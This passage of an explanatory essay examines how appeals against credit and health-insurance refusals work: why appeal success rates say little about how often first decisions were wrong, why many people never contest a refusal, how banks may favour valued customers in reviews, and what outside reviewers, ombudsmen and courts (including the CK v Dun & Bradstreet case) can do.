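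People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the 81.7 percent can't be read as the share of all refusals that were wrong. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, receive 50 appeals and correctly reverse 40 refusals.

| Result | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals appealed and reversed | 40 | 40 |
| Right refusals appealed and upheld | 10 | 10 |
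| Success rate of appeals | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 60 | 560 |

The first insurer is wrong in 10 percent of its refusals and the second in 60 percent, yet their appeal statistics are identical. This is because people with a good case against the first insurer are much more likely to appeal than people with a bad one, while most people with a good case against the second do not appeal.

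The real Medicare Advantage figures are consistent with nearly as wide a range of error rates. If every successful appeal corrected an error and all the other refusals were right, the error rate would be just under 10 percent. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, it would be about 98 percent. To narrow the range, somebody has to examine refusals that nobody appealed.

The American health department's inspector general did so in a 2022 report on prior authorisation, using a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Thirteen percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This is much closer to the lower limit, though the two sources cover different years and measure different things. An appeal can succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal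 may have been reasonable on the evidence then available. An error rate of 13 percent would still mean more than 400,000 wrong refusals among 3.2 million.

A low success rate on appeal can also mislead, because it may mean either that the first decisions were sound or that reviewers confirm them out of habit. The ICO recommends that organisations monitor how often their reviewers change contested decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A bank that follows this advice should also look at uncontested refusals, or it could improve its figures by making reviewers stricter with people who complain.

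### Who doesn't ask

Many people don't know that they can contest a decision. In a 2024 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation, more than half of people who hadn't challenged a medical bill they thought their insurance should cover said they weren't sure they had the right to. The credit directive now addresses this by requiring refusal letters to tell people that they can contest the decision.

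Others decide that an appeal isn't worth the effort. Suppose a successful appeal would bring someone €300, but writing letters and finding documents would take time and worry they value at €100. Appealing is worthwhile only if they think their chance of success is better than one in three. A person with a strong case who wrongly believes that firms never reverse a decision won't appeal. If the firm adds a long form and a telephone queue that raise the €100 to €200, the person needs to think the chance is better than two in three. Cigna's estimate that only 5 percent of people would appeal against a PXDX denial shows that a firm can consider how few people will appeal when it decides what to refuse.

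Some errors never lead to a request for review, because the loan is approved. The applicant with the good salary and the small pension ahead gets the loan and has nothing to contest. If the borrower can't repay two years later, the right to have a refusal reviewed is useless. Article 18 gives such a borrower one protection. The lender can't later cancel the contract or worsen its terms because it carried out the credit check incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

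### Customers who threaten to leave

A customer who contests a refusal often threatens to change banks. The threat isn't evidence that the refusal was wrong, but it gives the bank a reason to look again. Suppose a proper review costs €60. If the bank earns €400 a year from a customer and thinks a refusal raises the chance of their leaving by 30 percentage points, its expected loss is €120 in the first year alone, so the review is worthwhile. For a customer who brings in €40 a year, the expected loss is €12. A bank that treats reviews as a service to good customers will review the first customer's case and send the second a standard letter.

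A valued customer's advantage grows at each step. An adviser may tell them that a second look is possible, help with the documents and phone the analyst. Suppose 10 percent of valued customers ask for a review after a refusal and 40 percent of those requests succeed, while 4 percent of other customers ask and 20 percent succeed. Out of 1,000 refusals in each group, the bank reverses 40 for valued customers and eight for the rest. Valued customers who ask are only twice as likely to win, but refusals in their group are five times as likely to be reversed. An audit of success rates among customers who ask would miss most of that gap.

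A legal right to review helps the customers whom the bank wouldn't mind losing, since they no longer depend on its goodwill. Under the ICO's draft, organisations must apply the safeguards consistently and not "on an ad hoc discretionary basis". But consistent access doesn't guarantee equal attention. Both customers may get a review within a month, one from an analyst who phones about the pension and the other from someone who rereads the form. The bank can reduce this difference by sending all requests to one team, in the order they arrive, with no indication of what each customer is worth to the bank.

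The credit directive also requires the bank to refuse a loan when the review shows that repayment is unlikely, even if a customer it wants to keep threatens to close their accounts. In practice, this limit depends on the reviewer forecasting honestly, because a reviewer who wants to please the branch can call a doubtful repayment likely.

### Outside the bank

An outside body has no customer to keep and no earlier decision to defend, which can change the outcome. After Cigna refused Nick van Terheyden's claim for a blood test, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor reversed it. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own refusal of care must forward the case to an independent reviewer, so people who are too ill or discouraged to appeal a second time still get an outside opinion.

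Lending has no such automatic step. The man with the severance pay can complain to a data protection authority, which can order the bank to explain its decision or respect his right to a review. The authority won't normally decide whether the couple can afford the loan. An ombudsman can examine more of what happened, including whether the bank ignored the pension letter. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An ombudsman is more likely to order compensation or a new assessment than to make a bank lend.

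Courts can compel a firm to hand over information, but CK's case, which began over a €10-a-month phone contract, shows how slow they can be. The Austrian data protection authority sided with her, and in October 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company gave her nothing more. When she tried to have the decision enforced, the city of Vienna rejected her application, saying the company had already done enough. She sued again, and in 2022 the Viennese court referred questions to the EU court. It also noted signs that the information she had received was wrong, since it suggested she was creditworthy when her actual profile had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU judgment came in February 2025, more than five years after the federal court ruled in her favor, and sent the matter back to Vienna.

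Few people would pursue a case like that for their own benefit, but its result helps others. Every lender in the EU now knows that it can't answer a customer with a formula or a blanket reference to trade secrets. An internal review can also help others, on a smaller scale, if the bank applies what it learns to similar cases. After approving the couple's loan, the bank could search its recent red cases for other applicants who mentioned severance pay or a coming pension, and write to them. These applicants would get a second look even if they didn't know their rights or weren't worth keeping as customers.
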